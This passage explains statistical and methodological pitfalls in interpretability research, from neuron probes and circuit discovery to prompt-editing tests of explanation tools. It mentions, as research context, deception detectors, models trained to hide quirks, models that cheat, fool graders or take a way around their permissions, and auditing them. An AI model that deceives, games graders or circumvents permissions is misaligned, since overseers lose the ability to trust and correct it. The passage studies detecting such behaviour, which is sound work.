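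A held-out test does not rule out a unit's close copies, which would pass too. Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, re-examined a claim that a handful of neurons track whether a language model is making up an answer. They trained a probe on all 348,160 MLP neurons of Gemma 3 4B, with a penalty that pushes most of the weights to zero, and kept the few neurons whose weights were not zero. On held-out questions, the probe ranked a made-up answer above a correct one 97% of the time for biomedicine, 81% for general trivia and 63% for web searches, compared with 50% for guessing.

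Cavus and colleagues found that 19 of the 22 selected neurons they examined had a correlation above 0.7, positive or negative, with some neuron that the probe had left out. They didn't check the correlations for other neurons, so we can't tell whether the selected ones have more near-copies than the rest. When they repeated the selection on resampled data, the lists changed substantially, and when they used a penalty that spreads weight across correlated neurons, at most a quarter of the original selections stayed near the top. The held-out scores are therefore good evidence that these neurons' activations carry information about made-up answers, but weak evidence that these neurons are special.

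### When the thing detected is rare

A unit can pass every one of these tests and still be wrong most of the times it fires, if what it detects is rare. Suppose a latent is active on 99% of the inputs where a model is being deceptive and on 1% of ordinary inputs, and that 1 input in 1,000 is deceptive. In 100,000 inputs, the counts would be:

| | Latent active | Latent inactive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
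| Deceptive | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| Ordinary | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |
| Total | 1,098 | 98,902 | 100,000 |

The latent's precision is 99/1,098, or about 9%. The likelihood ratio of 0.99/0.01 = 99 is strong evidence, but the prior odds of deception were only 1 to 999, so the posterior odds are 99 to 999, or roughly 1 to 10.

A researcher who tested the same latent on equal numbers of deceptive and ordinary prompts would find it right 99% of the time. The usual summary score, the area under the ROC curve, would not reveal the problem either. It measures how often the signal ranks a random bad case above a random ordinary one, and *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) notes that such scores, unlike precision, do not depend on how rare the bad cases are.

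When bad cases are rare, catching more of them hardly improves precision. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) describes a hypothetical detector that catches 90% of attacks, again with 1 case in 1,000 being an attack. If it raises false alarms on 1% of ordinary cases, its precision is 8.3%, and catching 99% of attacks would add less than one percentage point. Cutting the false alarms to 0.1% instead would raise precision to 47.4%.

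*HALLMARK* (2026) estimates that if 2% of the references in papers were faulty, about 24 of every 25 references flagged by a checker based on GPT-5.1 would be false alarms. But checkers would rank in the same order by precision at any base rate, because the ranking depends only on the ratio of each checker's detection rate to its false-alarm rate. A balanced test can therefore show which of two latents is the better detector, but not whether either is good enough to use.

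The same calculation applies to the search for latents. If 70 of 70,000 latents track a concept, and a test passes 99% of those and 1% of the rest, about 69 real latents and 699 false ones will pass, so again only 9% of those that pass track the concept. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026) attributes the general argument to Ioannidis, who used it to explain why many published findings are false.

### Choices that readers never see

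Correcting for multiple tests requires knowing how many were run. If a researcher runs 20 independent analyses of pure noise, the chance that at least one reaches p < 0.05 is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. A study that could use any of 12 layers, 3 metrics and 4 prompt wordings has 144 possible analyses for each random seed. These overlap, so at least one false positive is less likely than it would be with 144 independent tests, but a reader who sees only one analysis can't make any correction.

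A researcher acting honestly may change the metric for a sensible reason, get a cleaner result and stop there. How much this matters depends on how much the results vary with such choices.

In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) measured this for EAP-IG, a popular method for finding circuits. EAP-IG estimates how much each connection in a model contributes to a behaviour, averages the estimates over a set of prompts, and keeps the highest-scoring connections as the circuit. To measure the overlap between two circuits, Méloux and colleagues divided the number of connections in both by the number in either, so identical circuits score 1.

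When the method was run on 100 random resamples of the same data, for three tasks and three small language models, the circuits it found had an average overlap of 0.56. Two circuits of equal size with that overlap share about 72% of their connections. This is far above chance, since two random sets of 20 connections out of tens of thousands would almost never share any. So the method finds something real, but more than a quarter of a typical circuit depends on which prompts were in the sample.

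Changing the settings could have a larger effect. Méloux and colleagues compared seven configurations of EAP-IG and related methods on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, using a task where the model has to complete a date range with a later year. Six of the circuits produced different outputs from the full model on 19 or 20% of prompts, so their accuracy gave almost no reason to prefer one over another. But they ranged from 10 to 28 connections, and the smallest shared only 3 with the most typical circuit. On a task about completing a sentence with the right name, one pair of circuits shared a single connection. That result is less troubling, because every circuit for that task differed from the model on at least 69% of prompts, and a careful researcher would have rejected them all.

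Some of this variation comes from the method and some from the model. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) changed how the method scores connections and got circuits that were at least as stable under resampling, and often more stable. Wording was a harder problem. When they searched for a circuit for each prompt separately in a grammar task, GPT-2 small's circuits fell into two groups by sentence template, with almost no overlap between the groups. Méloux and colleagues had found that paraphrasing changed circuits fairly little, with an average overlap of 0.80. The two results may be compatible, because averaging over a whole dataset can hide differences between individual prompts. If Wu and colleagues are right, a researcher who tries several templates and reports one may be describing a real circuit that the model uses only for that template.

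Scores for SAE latents vary too. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) studied auto-interpretability scores, which measure how well a language model can predict a latent's activations from a written description. In one test on the small model Pythia-160M, the random draw of example texts accounted for 59% of the variation in scores, and the design of the SAE for less than 7%. Average scores were fairly steady, but under three of the four scoring methods, the ten best latents from two different draws overlapped about as much as two random sets of ten would, or less. Anyone who picks a latent for its high score under those methods is therefore selecting largely on noise, and rescoring it on a fresh draw would show this.

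Méloux and colleagues recommend that papers report how much a circuit changes under at least 100 resamples, and tentatively suggest a minimum average overlap of 0.8 for calling it stable. The average EAP-IG circuit in their own resampling experiments falls below that minimum. Resampling can't reveal analyses that a researcher tried and dropped, so the researcher also has to commit to an analysis in advance. The plan in *Prevalence Determines Precision*, a study of financial data, was to claim an effect only if a certain measure reached 0.30. The measure came out at 0.068, and the paper doesn't claim an effect, though it reports a real temptation to relax the threshold.

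## Case studies of circuits and of single prompts

A circuit study goes further than a label on a single unit by describing how several components produce a behaviour together. Researchers usually test the description by intervening on those components. But they still choose the behaviour, the prompts and the measure of success, and an account that fits those prompts may fail on others.

### How GPT-2 small picks a name

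The best-known circuit study is *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022). It studies GPT-2 small, a language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each, on a task called *indirect object identification* (IOI). A typical prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The subject, John, appears twice, and the right completion is the indirect object, Mary.

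Wang and colleagues generated their prompts from 15 templates, which they filled with random names, places and objects. They measured success by the *logit difference*, here the logit for Mary minus the logit for John. A logit is the raw score a model gives a possible next token before it turns the scores into probabilities. The difference averaged 3.56 across 100,000 prompts. A difference of that size makes Mary about 35 times as probable as John. The model ranked the indirect object above the subject 99.3% of the time.

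To find the heads responsible, they developed a technique called path patching. They ran the model on an IOI prompt but replaced one head's output, along one route through the network, with its output on a version of the sentence containing three unrelated names. If the logit difference dropped, that route carried information the task needed. They began with heads that affect the output directly and worked backwards. The resulting account has three main steps:

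1. *Duplicate token heads* detect that a name has already appeared and pass on the position of its first appearance. *Induction heads*, working with heads that look at the previous token, supply the same information by another route.
2. *S-inhibition heads* (S stands for subject) carry this information to the end of the sentence, where it steers the next group of heads away from the repeated name.
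3. *Name mover heads* attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output.

The full circuit has 26 heads, and some of them don't fit this simple account. Two *negative name movers* make the correct answer less likely. Eight *backup name movers* take over the copying when researchers disable the ordinary ones. Wang and colleagues found the backups when they disabled all three name movers at once to check whether they had missed any heads. To their surprise, the logit difference fell by only 5%. From that experiment alone, a researcher would have concluded that the name movers hardly mattered.

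For some of the roles, Wang and colleagues measured a base rate. To check that name movers copy names in general, they calculated what each head would write if it attended only to a given name, and counted how often that name was among the five highest-scoring tokens. The name was among them more than 95% of the time for each name mover, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

### The circuit's own tests

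Wang and colleagues also tested the circuit as a whole. F(M) is the average logit difference of the full model M, and F(C) is that of the circuit C when every head outside it is disabled. They disabled a head by replacing its output with its average over the three-name prompts, which removes information about which name has which role but keeps information about the sentence's grammar.

Their first criterion, which they call faithfulness, concerns only the output. The gap |F(M) − F(C)| was 0.46, or 13% of 3.56, so the circuit achieved 87% of the model's performance. *Completeness* is more demanding. For any set K of heads in the circuit, disabling K should have the same effect on the circuit as on the full model, so the quantity

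|F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

should be small. There are too many sets to try them all. The difference was small for random sets and for whole classes of heads, but a search that built up the worst set one head at a time found differences as large as 3.09, nearly the size of the whole effect. The last criterion, *minimality*, requires every head to matter once some set of the others is missing. Every head passed, though a few changed the logit difference by little more than 1% of its original value.

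They then compared the circuit with a simpler one that left out the backup and negative heads. The simpler circuit scored slightly better on faithfulness, with a gap of 0.1 instead of 0.46. It did much worse on completeness when they disabled random sets or whole classes of heads, although the step-by-step search produced similarly large failures in both circuits. Faithfulness therefore gave no reason to prefer the fuller circuit, and the evidence for it came from disabling further heads. The comparison was with a rival explanation, so it doesn't show how well randomly chosen heads would have done.

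### Prompts outside the templates

All of these tests used the same 15 templates, which limits what they can show. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this limit with one of the name mover heads. Patching that head can show that it affects the answer under the conditions tested, but not that it will do so on every prompt of this kind.

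Wang and colleagues ran an initial test on text that departs from the templates. If the model relies on detecting a repeated name, it should make more mistakes when both names are repeated. They inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" between the clause that introduces the two people and the clause in which John gives something away. In the control passages, the extra sentence mentioned John instead.

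| Prompts | Average logit difference | Subject ranked above indirect object |
|---|---|---|
| Original templates | 3.55 | 0.7% |
| Extra mention of the subject | 3.64 | 0.4% |
| Extra mention of the indirect object | 1.23 | 23.4% |

The control rules out the extra sentence as the cause of the errors. The result supports the claim that duplication matters, but it leaves unclear which rule the model follows, because two rules give the right answer on all the original templates: "choose the name that isn't the subject of the last clause" and "discard any name that appears twice". When both names appear twice, the first rule still gives Mary, while the second discards both, leaving no name to choose. An error rate of 23% is too high for the first rule and too low for a random choice between the two names, so neither rule describes what the model does on these prompts. Wang and colleagues found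 that the S-inhibition heads also attended to the second "Mary" here, and they describe the mechanism as beyond their analysis. They concede that someone could have found such prompts without knowing the circuit.

Even within the task, the model's measured accuracy depends on what counts as a correct answer. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of 79.7% for GPT-2 small on IOI and treats about 80% as normal. The 99.3% figure counts an answer as correct if the model ranks Mary above John, so the 79.7% figure probably comes from a stricter measure, such as whether the model ranks Mary above every other token. If so, the model fails to produce the name on about a fifth of prompts, and a circuit described by its average effect may not explain the model's behavior on those prompts well.

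Evidence from other tasks also suggests caution. Joshi and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Miller and colleagues as an example of circuits that are brittle when the inputs change, and Wu, Tonin and Cevher found that GPT-2 small's circuits for a grammar task fell into groups by sentence template. Wang and colleagues looked briefly at GPT-2 medium, the next larger model, and found a similarly small set of heads acting directly on the output, but some of these heads did not attend to either name.

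### When two rules fit the same data

Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, created this kind of ambiguity on purpose. They trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of brackets as valid or invalid. One rule counts a string as valid if it has as many opening brackets as closing ones. The other checks nesting, which also requires that closing brackets never outnumber opening ones when reading from the left. The string ")(" passes the first rule and fails the second. Every training string satisfied both rules or neither, so a model could score perfectly with either one.

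All the models reached at least 99% accuracy on strings like those they had trained on. Li and colleagues then gave them 1,000 strings on which the rules disagree. Most models fell into two clusters, one for each rule, but a few judged the new strings by their first bracket alone. They can't have been using that shortcut on familiar strings, because it gets half of the invalid ones wrong. Li and colleagues suspect that these models picked up the shortcut early in training and later learned to suppress it only on familiar data.

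They used only a model's attention on familiar strings to predict which rule it would follow on new ones. They called a head *hierarchical* if, on at least 80% of the relevant strings, its attention separated the positions where closing brackets outnumbered opening ones from all other positions. Models with such a head usually followed the nesting rule on the new strings.

Deletion experiments contradicted the obvious explanation that these heads carry out the nesting rule. Some types of hierarchical head worked against the rule. In a second experiment, with 79 models that turned English statements into questions, a similar attention pattern predicted the models' behaviour on new sentences, but deleting the heads did not change that behaviour. A pattern can thus be a reliable sign of a rule without being part of how the network applies it. Li and colleagues could establish that the pattern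 predicted behaviour only because they compared many models, whereas a case study usually covers one.

The effect of deleting a head on familiar strings was only weakly correlated with its effect on new ones. These models have at most three layers, so the result may not carry over to GPT-2. If it does, the importance of a name mover on 15 templates may be a poor guide to its importance on other prompts.

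*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) makes a related argument about translation, where a model's choice of grammatical gender might depend on gender directly or on the profession mentioned in the sentence. Repeating the analysis would confirm both readings, so researchers have to find unfamiliar inputs on which the two predict different translations.

### One prompt in Claude 3.5 Haiku

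Lindsey and colleagues study a far larger model, mostly one prompt at a time. Their introductory example is "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "Austin". The model could have worked this out in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to Austin, or memorised the answer from a similar sentence.

They first trained a replacement for the model's MLP blocks that produces roughly the same activations from 30 million candidate features. For the Dallas prompt, they used it to draw an *attribution graph*, a diagram of which active features contributed to which others and to the output. They named each feature based on text examples that activate it, and grouped related features by hand under labels such as "Texas" and "say Austin". The graph contained both the two-step route and a parallel shortcut.

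Because the replacement model is imperfect, the researchers treated the graph as a hypothesis and tested it on the original model. Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" features, left the "say a capital" features largely unaffected, and made the model name other state capitals. They then replaced the "Texas" features with the "California" features from a matching prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento".

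That swap is strong evidence for an intermediate step. Damage to a model can easily stop it from saying "Austin", but would very rarely make it name the capital of the state that the researchers had inserted. Lindsey and colleagues had also fixed their labels and groups before measuring the effects, so they couldn't adjust them to fit the results. Some of the other checks are weaker because the technique holds part of the network at preset values, which guarantees that certain effects agree with the graph. The researchers therefore rely most on changes in the model's output.

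"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" reports that its attribution graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts tried, and the published cases come from that quarter. It says that even in these cases, the discoveries cover only a small fraction of what the model does. It describes the cases as existence proofs and as "undoubtedly a biased sample". The researchers suspect, but can't guarantee, that similar mechanisms operate elsewhere.

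The figure of a quarter measures how often the method succeeds, not how often the model reasons in steps. On the other three quarters of prompts, the model might use the same mechanisms, undetected by the method, or quite different ones. The same problem arises in their study of rhyming couplets. In about half of the poems they examined, they found that the model activated features for a rhyme word before starting the line that would end with it. In the rest, either the model didn't plan or the replacement model had no feature for the planned word. Yet they claim in the introduction that the model "routinely" uses several reasoning steps internally, and existence proofs can't support a claim about frequency.

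### Claims stronger than the evidence

A paper can also make a stronger kind of claim than its evidence supports. Joshi and colleagues examined this in a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers, using a three-rung scale from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The lowest rung covers associations, which a probe can establish. The middle rung covers the effects of interventions such as patching. The top rung covers counterfactuals, meaning what would have happened on the same input had something been different. The study also assigned to this rung claims that a mechanism is necessary or unique.

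Each claim received one score for its method and another for its wording. Of the 185 claims with valid scores, 53.5% used wording from a higher rung than the method could support, with a 95% interval of roughly 44% to 63%. In the most common mismatch, a paper had evidence from interventions but wrote that a component "encodes" something, or that the researchers had found "the circuit". The 16 papers on circuit discovery had the highest average rate, at 64%.

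Claude Opus 4.5 did most of the annotating, extracting the claims and scoring them with a written codebook. Seven models, including Opus 4.5, then scored the same claims independently. Their agreement was 0.66 for the methods and 0.56 for the wording, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. People defined the rungs, reviewed the reasoning on a set of calibration examples, and arranged a check of 43 claims against the original papers. The check led to corrections for 16% of those claims, mostly for minor errors such as where in the paper a claim appeared. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that the models may agree partly because they were trained on the same literature.

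The codebook was also quite literal, counting "the circuit" as a claim that no other circuit exists, although the phrase may just refer to the one the researchers found. Of the 99 claims scored as overreaching, 12 were scored that way only because of a definite article or a conventional verb. Without those 12, the overreach rate drops to 47.0%. The codebook scored "may encode" the same as "encodes", but the annotator's notes recorded an explicit hedge for only 3 of the 99.

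Joshi and colleagues warn against citing the rate as evidence that the findings are untrustworthy. The rate measures what a reader could infer from the wording, and the papers were not a random sample. Wang and colleagues, for example, call their result "a circuit" in the title but list several gaps in the circuit. A reader who later sees "the IOI circuit" in another paper may never learn about those gaps.

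### Which cases readers get to see

Readers can't tell from careful wording how the researchers chose their cases. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) defines cherry-picking for counterfactual explanations, which describe how an input would have to change for a model to decide differently. A bank might tell a rejected applicant that an extra £3,000 of income would have secured the loan, when living in another postcode would have done so too. Both explanations are true, but the bank may prefer to give the first.

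The paper defines *cherry-picking* in terms of the set of explanations that a stated procedure allows and a utility function that ranks them by how well they suit the provider. A provider cherry-picks by using this ranking to choose from the allowed explanations and by withholding examples that would undermine their account.

An outsider may be unable to detect cherry-picking even with full access to the procedure. In the paper's experiments, valid explanations often varied more among themselves than cherry-picked ones differed from the rest on standard measures, such as how small or plausible the suggested change was. Detection is realistic when the procedure leaves little room for choice, for instance by prescribing the random seed and the rule for selecting among candidates, because anyone can then rerun it and check whether it produces the same explanation. The paper therefore recommends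 reproducible and standardised procedures over attempts to detect cherry-picking afterwards.

Researchers doing a circuit study can pick their published examples from every prompt they tried, and they may be tempted to pick the ones with the clearest graphs. Lindsey and colleagues say openly that they did this, and they give a rough success rate, which is more than most papers do. But rerunning the method on the Dallas prompt would only confirm the published result. To learn how typical that result is, researchers would need to choose a list of prompts before drawing any graphs and report what happened on all of them.

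### Reading the transcript as a baseline

Even a case chosen at random leaves open how much the tool contributed. A researcher who reads a model's activations has normally read the prompt and the response as well, and may have been able to reach the same explanation from those alone. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, measured this with a system called CHIVE, which finds odd behaviour in language models and works out its causes by editing prompts. It has four steps:

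1. *Sample.* The model under study answers each prompt 30 times. Most of the prompts come from real conversations with chatbots.
2. *Screen.* A second model, Claude Opus 4.6 in the main evaluation, reads the answers and flags unexpected behaviour. It also writes a yes-or-no question that identifies the behaviour in a single answer.
3. *Investigate.* The second model edits the prompt in various ways, usually 10 to 15 for the evaluation data, and collects 30 new answers for each version. Another model applies the yes-or-no question to every answer.
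4. *Verify.* A judge scores how well the experiments support the proposed cause, and the researchers keep only the investigations with high scores.

In one case, Google's Gemma 3 27B had to explain a short program containing a function randomNum(max, min). With the inputs 10 and 2, the function returns whole numbers from 2 to 11, but Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9. It made this kind of mistake in 26 of 30 answers. When the investigator renamed the inputs "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in 1 of 30, so the misleading names evidently caused it.

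Karvonen and colleagues turned such experiments into a prediction test. A predictor, normally Claude Opus 4.8, reads the transcript and a proposed edit, then estimates the probability that the edit would change the rate of the behaviour by at least 30 percentage points. They counted that claim as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15, and excluded changes in between. Each rate is based on 30 answers, so the difference between two rates has a standard error of up to 13 points, and chance would seldom produce a change of 50. Excluding the middle also makes the test cases more clear-cut than most real questions about a model.

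Some predictors could also make up to five calls to one of three tools that read Gemma's activations. The first, an *activation oracle*, is a language model trained to answer questions about activations. The second, a *natural-language autoencoder*, describes an activation in a sentence or more of text. The third was an SAE with written descriptions of its latents. The scores below are areas under the ROC curve, so guessing would score 0.5.

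| Predictor | Transcript only | With activation oracle | With natural-language autoencoder | With SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

No tool beat reading the transcript alone, and two made Gemini perform clearly worse. The test covered 1,294 claims, filtered to those with a concrete cause and a single, repeatable edit. The result was the same on all 4,433 unfiltered claims, on a second target model, and with different numbers of tool calls.

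The predictors did use the tools' output. With the natural-language autoencoder, Opus changed its answer on 16% of true claims and 10% of false ones, mostly towards predicting no effect. Its accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on true claims and rose from 74% to 81% on false ones, so the gains and losses roughly cancelled out.

The tools' output usually mentioned both the edited feature and the behaviour, but hardly ever connected the two. Across 479 edits that changed the behaviour, the autoencoder's descriptions stated the cause in only three cases. Weaker hints in favour of the proposed cause appeared for 47% of true claims but also for 30% of false ones, a likelihood ratio of about 1.6. Most of that information was already in the transcript, and adding the hints to the transcript-only prediction improved the score by just 0.001.

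The autoencoder's descriptions can also mislead the predictor. In one case the user had named no Twitch channel, but Gemma looked up "xqc", a name it had copied from the default setting of an unrelated tool. The descriptions mentioned famous streamers, and because xqc is one, the predictor wrongly predicted that changing the default would make no difference. With the transcript alone, it had leaned towards the right answer.

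The transcript can also mislead. When Qwen3-8B, a model that writes out its reasoning, had to choose shows from a list for a story, it always included *Phineas and Ferb*, citing the show's popularity. The show was first on the list, and when the investigator moved it to the end, Qwen chose it in only 4 of 30 answers. The transcript-only score is therefore a baseline that tools should beat, and it is well below a perfect score.

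### How far the result reaches

Karvonen and colleagues call their test a proxy. Anyone who can run the model can try an edit and see the result, so nobody needs a tool to predict it. Interpretability tools matter most when no such check exists, for example when researchers ask whether a model behaved well because it suspected, without saying so, that it was being tested. The behaviours in CHIVE are also simpler than those that worry safety researchers. Many are coding mistakes or odd choices in a story, whereas a model that writes code to fool its grader may have a more distinct internal representation of what it is doing.

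The test also excluded interventions on activations, because they would nearly amount to running the experiment that the predictor was supposed to predict. The result therefore applies only to tools that read activations without changing them, not to the patching in the IOI study or the feature swaps in the Dallas example. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that finding causes may require access to a model's weights or circuits.

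The same kinds of tools had helped in earlier tests, in which researchers trained a model to hide a quirk and an auditor tried to uncover it. These quirks often show up in the activations as a concept that is absent from the prompt, such as a secret word, but the cause of ordinary behaviour is usually in the prompt, where a reader can already see it.

In a blog post accompanying the paper, Karvonen and colleagues apply the result to system cards, the reports that AI companies publish about new models. Most of the team works at Anthropic, which often uses these tools in its own system cards. They note that most case studies in system cards lack a transcript-reading baseline, so it is generally impossible to tell how much evidence the tools added. Many of the cases concern what a model believed, for instance that a way around its permissions was legitimate. Such a finding reassures people only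 because it suggests that the model would have held back had it believed otherwise, and the tools did not help with causal claims of this kind. Karvonen and colleagues would treat such a claim as suggestive until an experiment confirms it.

Editing the prompt is the most direct experiment available. The post *Why did my model do that?*, which investigates models that cheated or deceived, recommends reading the model's written reasoning to form hypotheses and calls prompt edits by far the most effective way to test them. It adds that it can be hard to tell what an edit has changed, because one new phrase may change several parts of the model's interpretation of a situation.

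Tools that can't settle a question might still lead researchers to explanations that nobody had considered. The Transformer Circuits Thread paper that introduced natural-language autoencoders presents several such cases, including one in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answered an English prompt in Russian. The paper also checks these cases with independent methods. Karvonen and colleagues described four of the paper's cases to two older Claude models, leaving out the causes, and asked for five guesses at each cause. For every case, the published cause was among a model's first three guesses in at least 6 of 10 attempts. Both models had finished training before the paper came out, so they couldn't have memorised its answers. However, one of the four cases was planning in rhymes, which Lindsey and colleagues had already reported in March 2025, and the newer model's training data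 may have included accounts of it.

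## Comparing a model with a known rule or algorithm

Some claims about a model's internals start from a rule that people already know, such as addition or gradient descent. A researcher shows that the model's outputs match the rule's and concludes that the model follows the rule. The argument runs:

1. On the tested inputs, the model gives the same outputs as rule R.
2. R is the simplest rule that fits those outputs.
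3. So the model computes R.

Another rule could agree with R on every tested input and differ elsewhere. Researchers appeal to simplicity to exclude such rules, but a rule that is short in English or algebra may be harder for a network to learn than a longer one. Even if the model's outputs matched R's on every possible input, the model could compute them differently. Two programs can always produce the same sorted lists of names, one by repeatedly swapping neighbours that are out of order and the other by splitting the list in half, sorting each half and merging the results.

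### Weak and strong equivalence

Two systems are *weakly equivalent* if they give the same output for every input. They are *strongly equivalent* if they also use the same algorithm, so that their intermediate steps correspond. The two sorting programs are weakly but not strongly equivalent.

*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) makes the same distinction for explanations of neural networks. An explanation has behavioural faithfulness if it produces the model's outputs. It has explanatory faithfulness if the intermediate values it predicts at each layer also closely match the model's activations. The 87% that Wang and colleagues reported for their name-picking circuit measures behavioural faithfulness.

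Even weak equivalence takes a lot of testing. Suppose two rules disagree on 1% of inputs. A random test misses the disagreement with probability 0.99, so the chance that 100 independent tests all miss it is

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37, or 37%

To bring that chance down to 5%, a researcher needs

n = ln(0.05) / ln(0.99) ≈ 298

or about 300 tests. The number grows in proportion as disagreements get rarer, so two rules that disagree on 1 input in 10,000 would need about 30,000 tests.

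The calculation also assumes that the disagreements can appear in the test data. In Li and colleagues' bracket experiment, every training string satisfied both rules or neither, so no number of similar strings could have distinguished the two rules. A researcher who can name both rules in advance can write inputs on which they disagree, and doesn't need random tests.

### High scores from shallow rules

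McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, did this for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. They suspected that models were using three shortcuts:

- *Lexical overlap:* accept any conclusion made of words from the first sentence. From "The judge thanked the lawyer", this wrongly gives "The lawyer thanked the judge".
- *Subsequence:* accept any unbroken stretch of the first sentence. From "The judge near the lawyer slept", this wrongly gives "The lawyer slept".
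- *Constituent:* accept any complete grammatical unit within it. From "If the train was late, the judge walked", this wrongly gives "The train was late".

These shortcuts usually give the right answer on common kinds of sentences, so a model that relies on them can do well on an ordinary test set. McCoy and colleagues built a test set, HANS, with many examples on which the shortcuts fail. BERT and other models trained on a standard collection of sentence pairs did very poorly on it. This is strong evidence that the models had not learned the general rule. It is somewhat weaker evidence that they used these particular shortcuts, because a model could fail the same examples for another reason.

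Kodner, Payne and Heinz (2023), in *Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century*, raise a similar worry about tests of grammar in which a model passes if it gives a grammatical sentence a higher probability than an ungrammatical counterpart. They argue that the paired sentences often differ in other ways too, and that a model could use those differences without knowing the grammatical rule.

Newer models can find unintended rules as well. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) gave three reasoning models 480 puzzles in which the solver works out how one coloured grid turns into another. With the grids written as numbers, OpenAI's o3 produced the correct grid for up to 77% of the puzzles, compared with 73% for people who saw the grids as pictures. When asked for the rule behind each answer, the models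 gave the intended rule considerably less often than people did.

In one puzzle, the answer is the colour in the middle of a row. Claude Sonnet 4 instead took the colours that appeared least often, sorted them by their code numbers and returned the one with the second smallest number. The codes were arbitrary labels, but this rule fitted all the demonstrations and gave the right answer on the test grid. A row with the same colours in a different order could have shown that the rule was wrong.

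The models might not have used the rules they wrote down. Beger and colleagues found that the stated rule led to the model's own output grid in more than 90% of the cases they examined. But this check also compares only outputs, so it does not show which procedure the model used.

### Is in-context learning gradient descent?

A language model can often do a new task after reading a few worked examples in its prompt, such as film reviews marked positive or negative. This is *in-context learning*, and it leaves the model's weights unchanged. *Finetuning*, the ordinary way to teach a model from examples, changes the weights. It uses *gradient descent*, the usual training method, which adjusts the weights in small steps to reduce the error. Dai, Sun and colleagues (2022) proposed in *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?* that in-context learning is a hidden form of finetuning.

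Their argument begins with algebra. Take a simple layer that multiplies its input x by a table of weights W₀. If gradient descent trains it on examples x₁, x₂ and so on, its output becomes

W₀x + Σ eᵢ(xᵢ · x)

where eᵢ is the correction that example i calls for, scaled by the size of the training step, and xᵢ · x measures how similar example i is to the new input. An attention head works in a related way. Each earlier token supplies a *key* kᵢ and a *value* vᵢ, and the head compares its *query* q with each key to decide how much of the value to add. Dai and colleagues removed a step called the softmax, which turns these comparisons into positive weights that sum to 1, along with a scaling factor. The head's output is then

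W₀q + Σ vᵢ(kᵢ · q)

where W₀ now stands for the effect of the rest of the prompt and the sum runs over the tokens in the examples. The two expressions have the same form, so the examples in a prompt act on the output like a change to the weights.

However, the algebra holds for any keys and values, including those of a network with random weights. For attention to be gradient descent, the values would also have to be corrections that reduce an error. Dai and colleagues treat them as corrections by analogy, so support for the claim has to come from their experiments.

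They compared in-context learning with finetuning in two GPT-style models of 1.3 and 2.7 billion weights, on six text classification datasets. To keep the comparison close, they finetuned only the weights that produce keys and values, used the same examples in the same order (at most 32), and took one training step per example. They reported three measures:

- *Predictions.* They took the test examples that finetuning got right and the original model, with no examples in its prompt, got wrong. In-context learning also got 86% of these right in the smaller model and 89% in the larger.
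- *Attention outputs.* They measured how each method changed the output of every attention layer, and calculated the cosine similarity of the two changes. This is 1 for changes in the same direction and about 0 for unrelated ones. It averaged 0.19 and 0.23 in the two models, against about 0 for random changes.
- *Attention maps.* They compared how strongly each token attended to others under the two methods. In the smaller model, the similarity rose from 0.34 before finetuning to 0.44 after it.

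The prediction measure has no baseline. On SST2, a sentiment dataset, the smaller model got 92.7% of all test examples right with in-context learning. Its score of 91.8% on the examples that finetuning had corrected is therefore about what we would expect if the two methods were unrelated. Their overall accuracies also differ a great deal, since finetuning reached only 73.9% on SST2, not much above the original model's 70.5%. Part of this gap may arise because Dai and colleagues chose examples that performed well in the prompt.

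### The same comparison with untrained models

Random changes are a weak control for the attention measures. In-context learning and finetuning process the same text with the same network, so the changes they cause might be somewhat similar even if the model learns nothing from the prompt. Deutch, Magar and colleagues (2023), in *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited*, therefore repeated the comparison with untrained models, which can't learn from a prompt. They used the 1.3-billion-weight model and corrected both attention measures. Each figure below averages three runs.

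| Dataset | Attention outputs, trained | Attention outputs, untrained | Attention maps, trained | Attention maps, untrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| SST5 | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.31 | 0.05 |
| MR | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.16 |
| Subj | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| CB | 0.11 | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.26 |

The trained and untrained models did about equally well on attention outputs, each averaging 0.09. A version that kept the trained word embeddings but had random weights elsewhere averaged 0.12. This measure is therefore no evidence that the model learned gradient descent during training.

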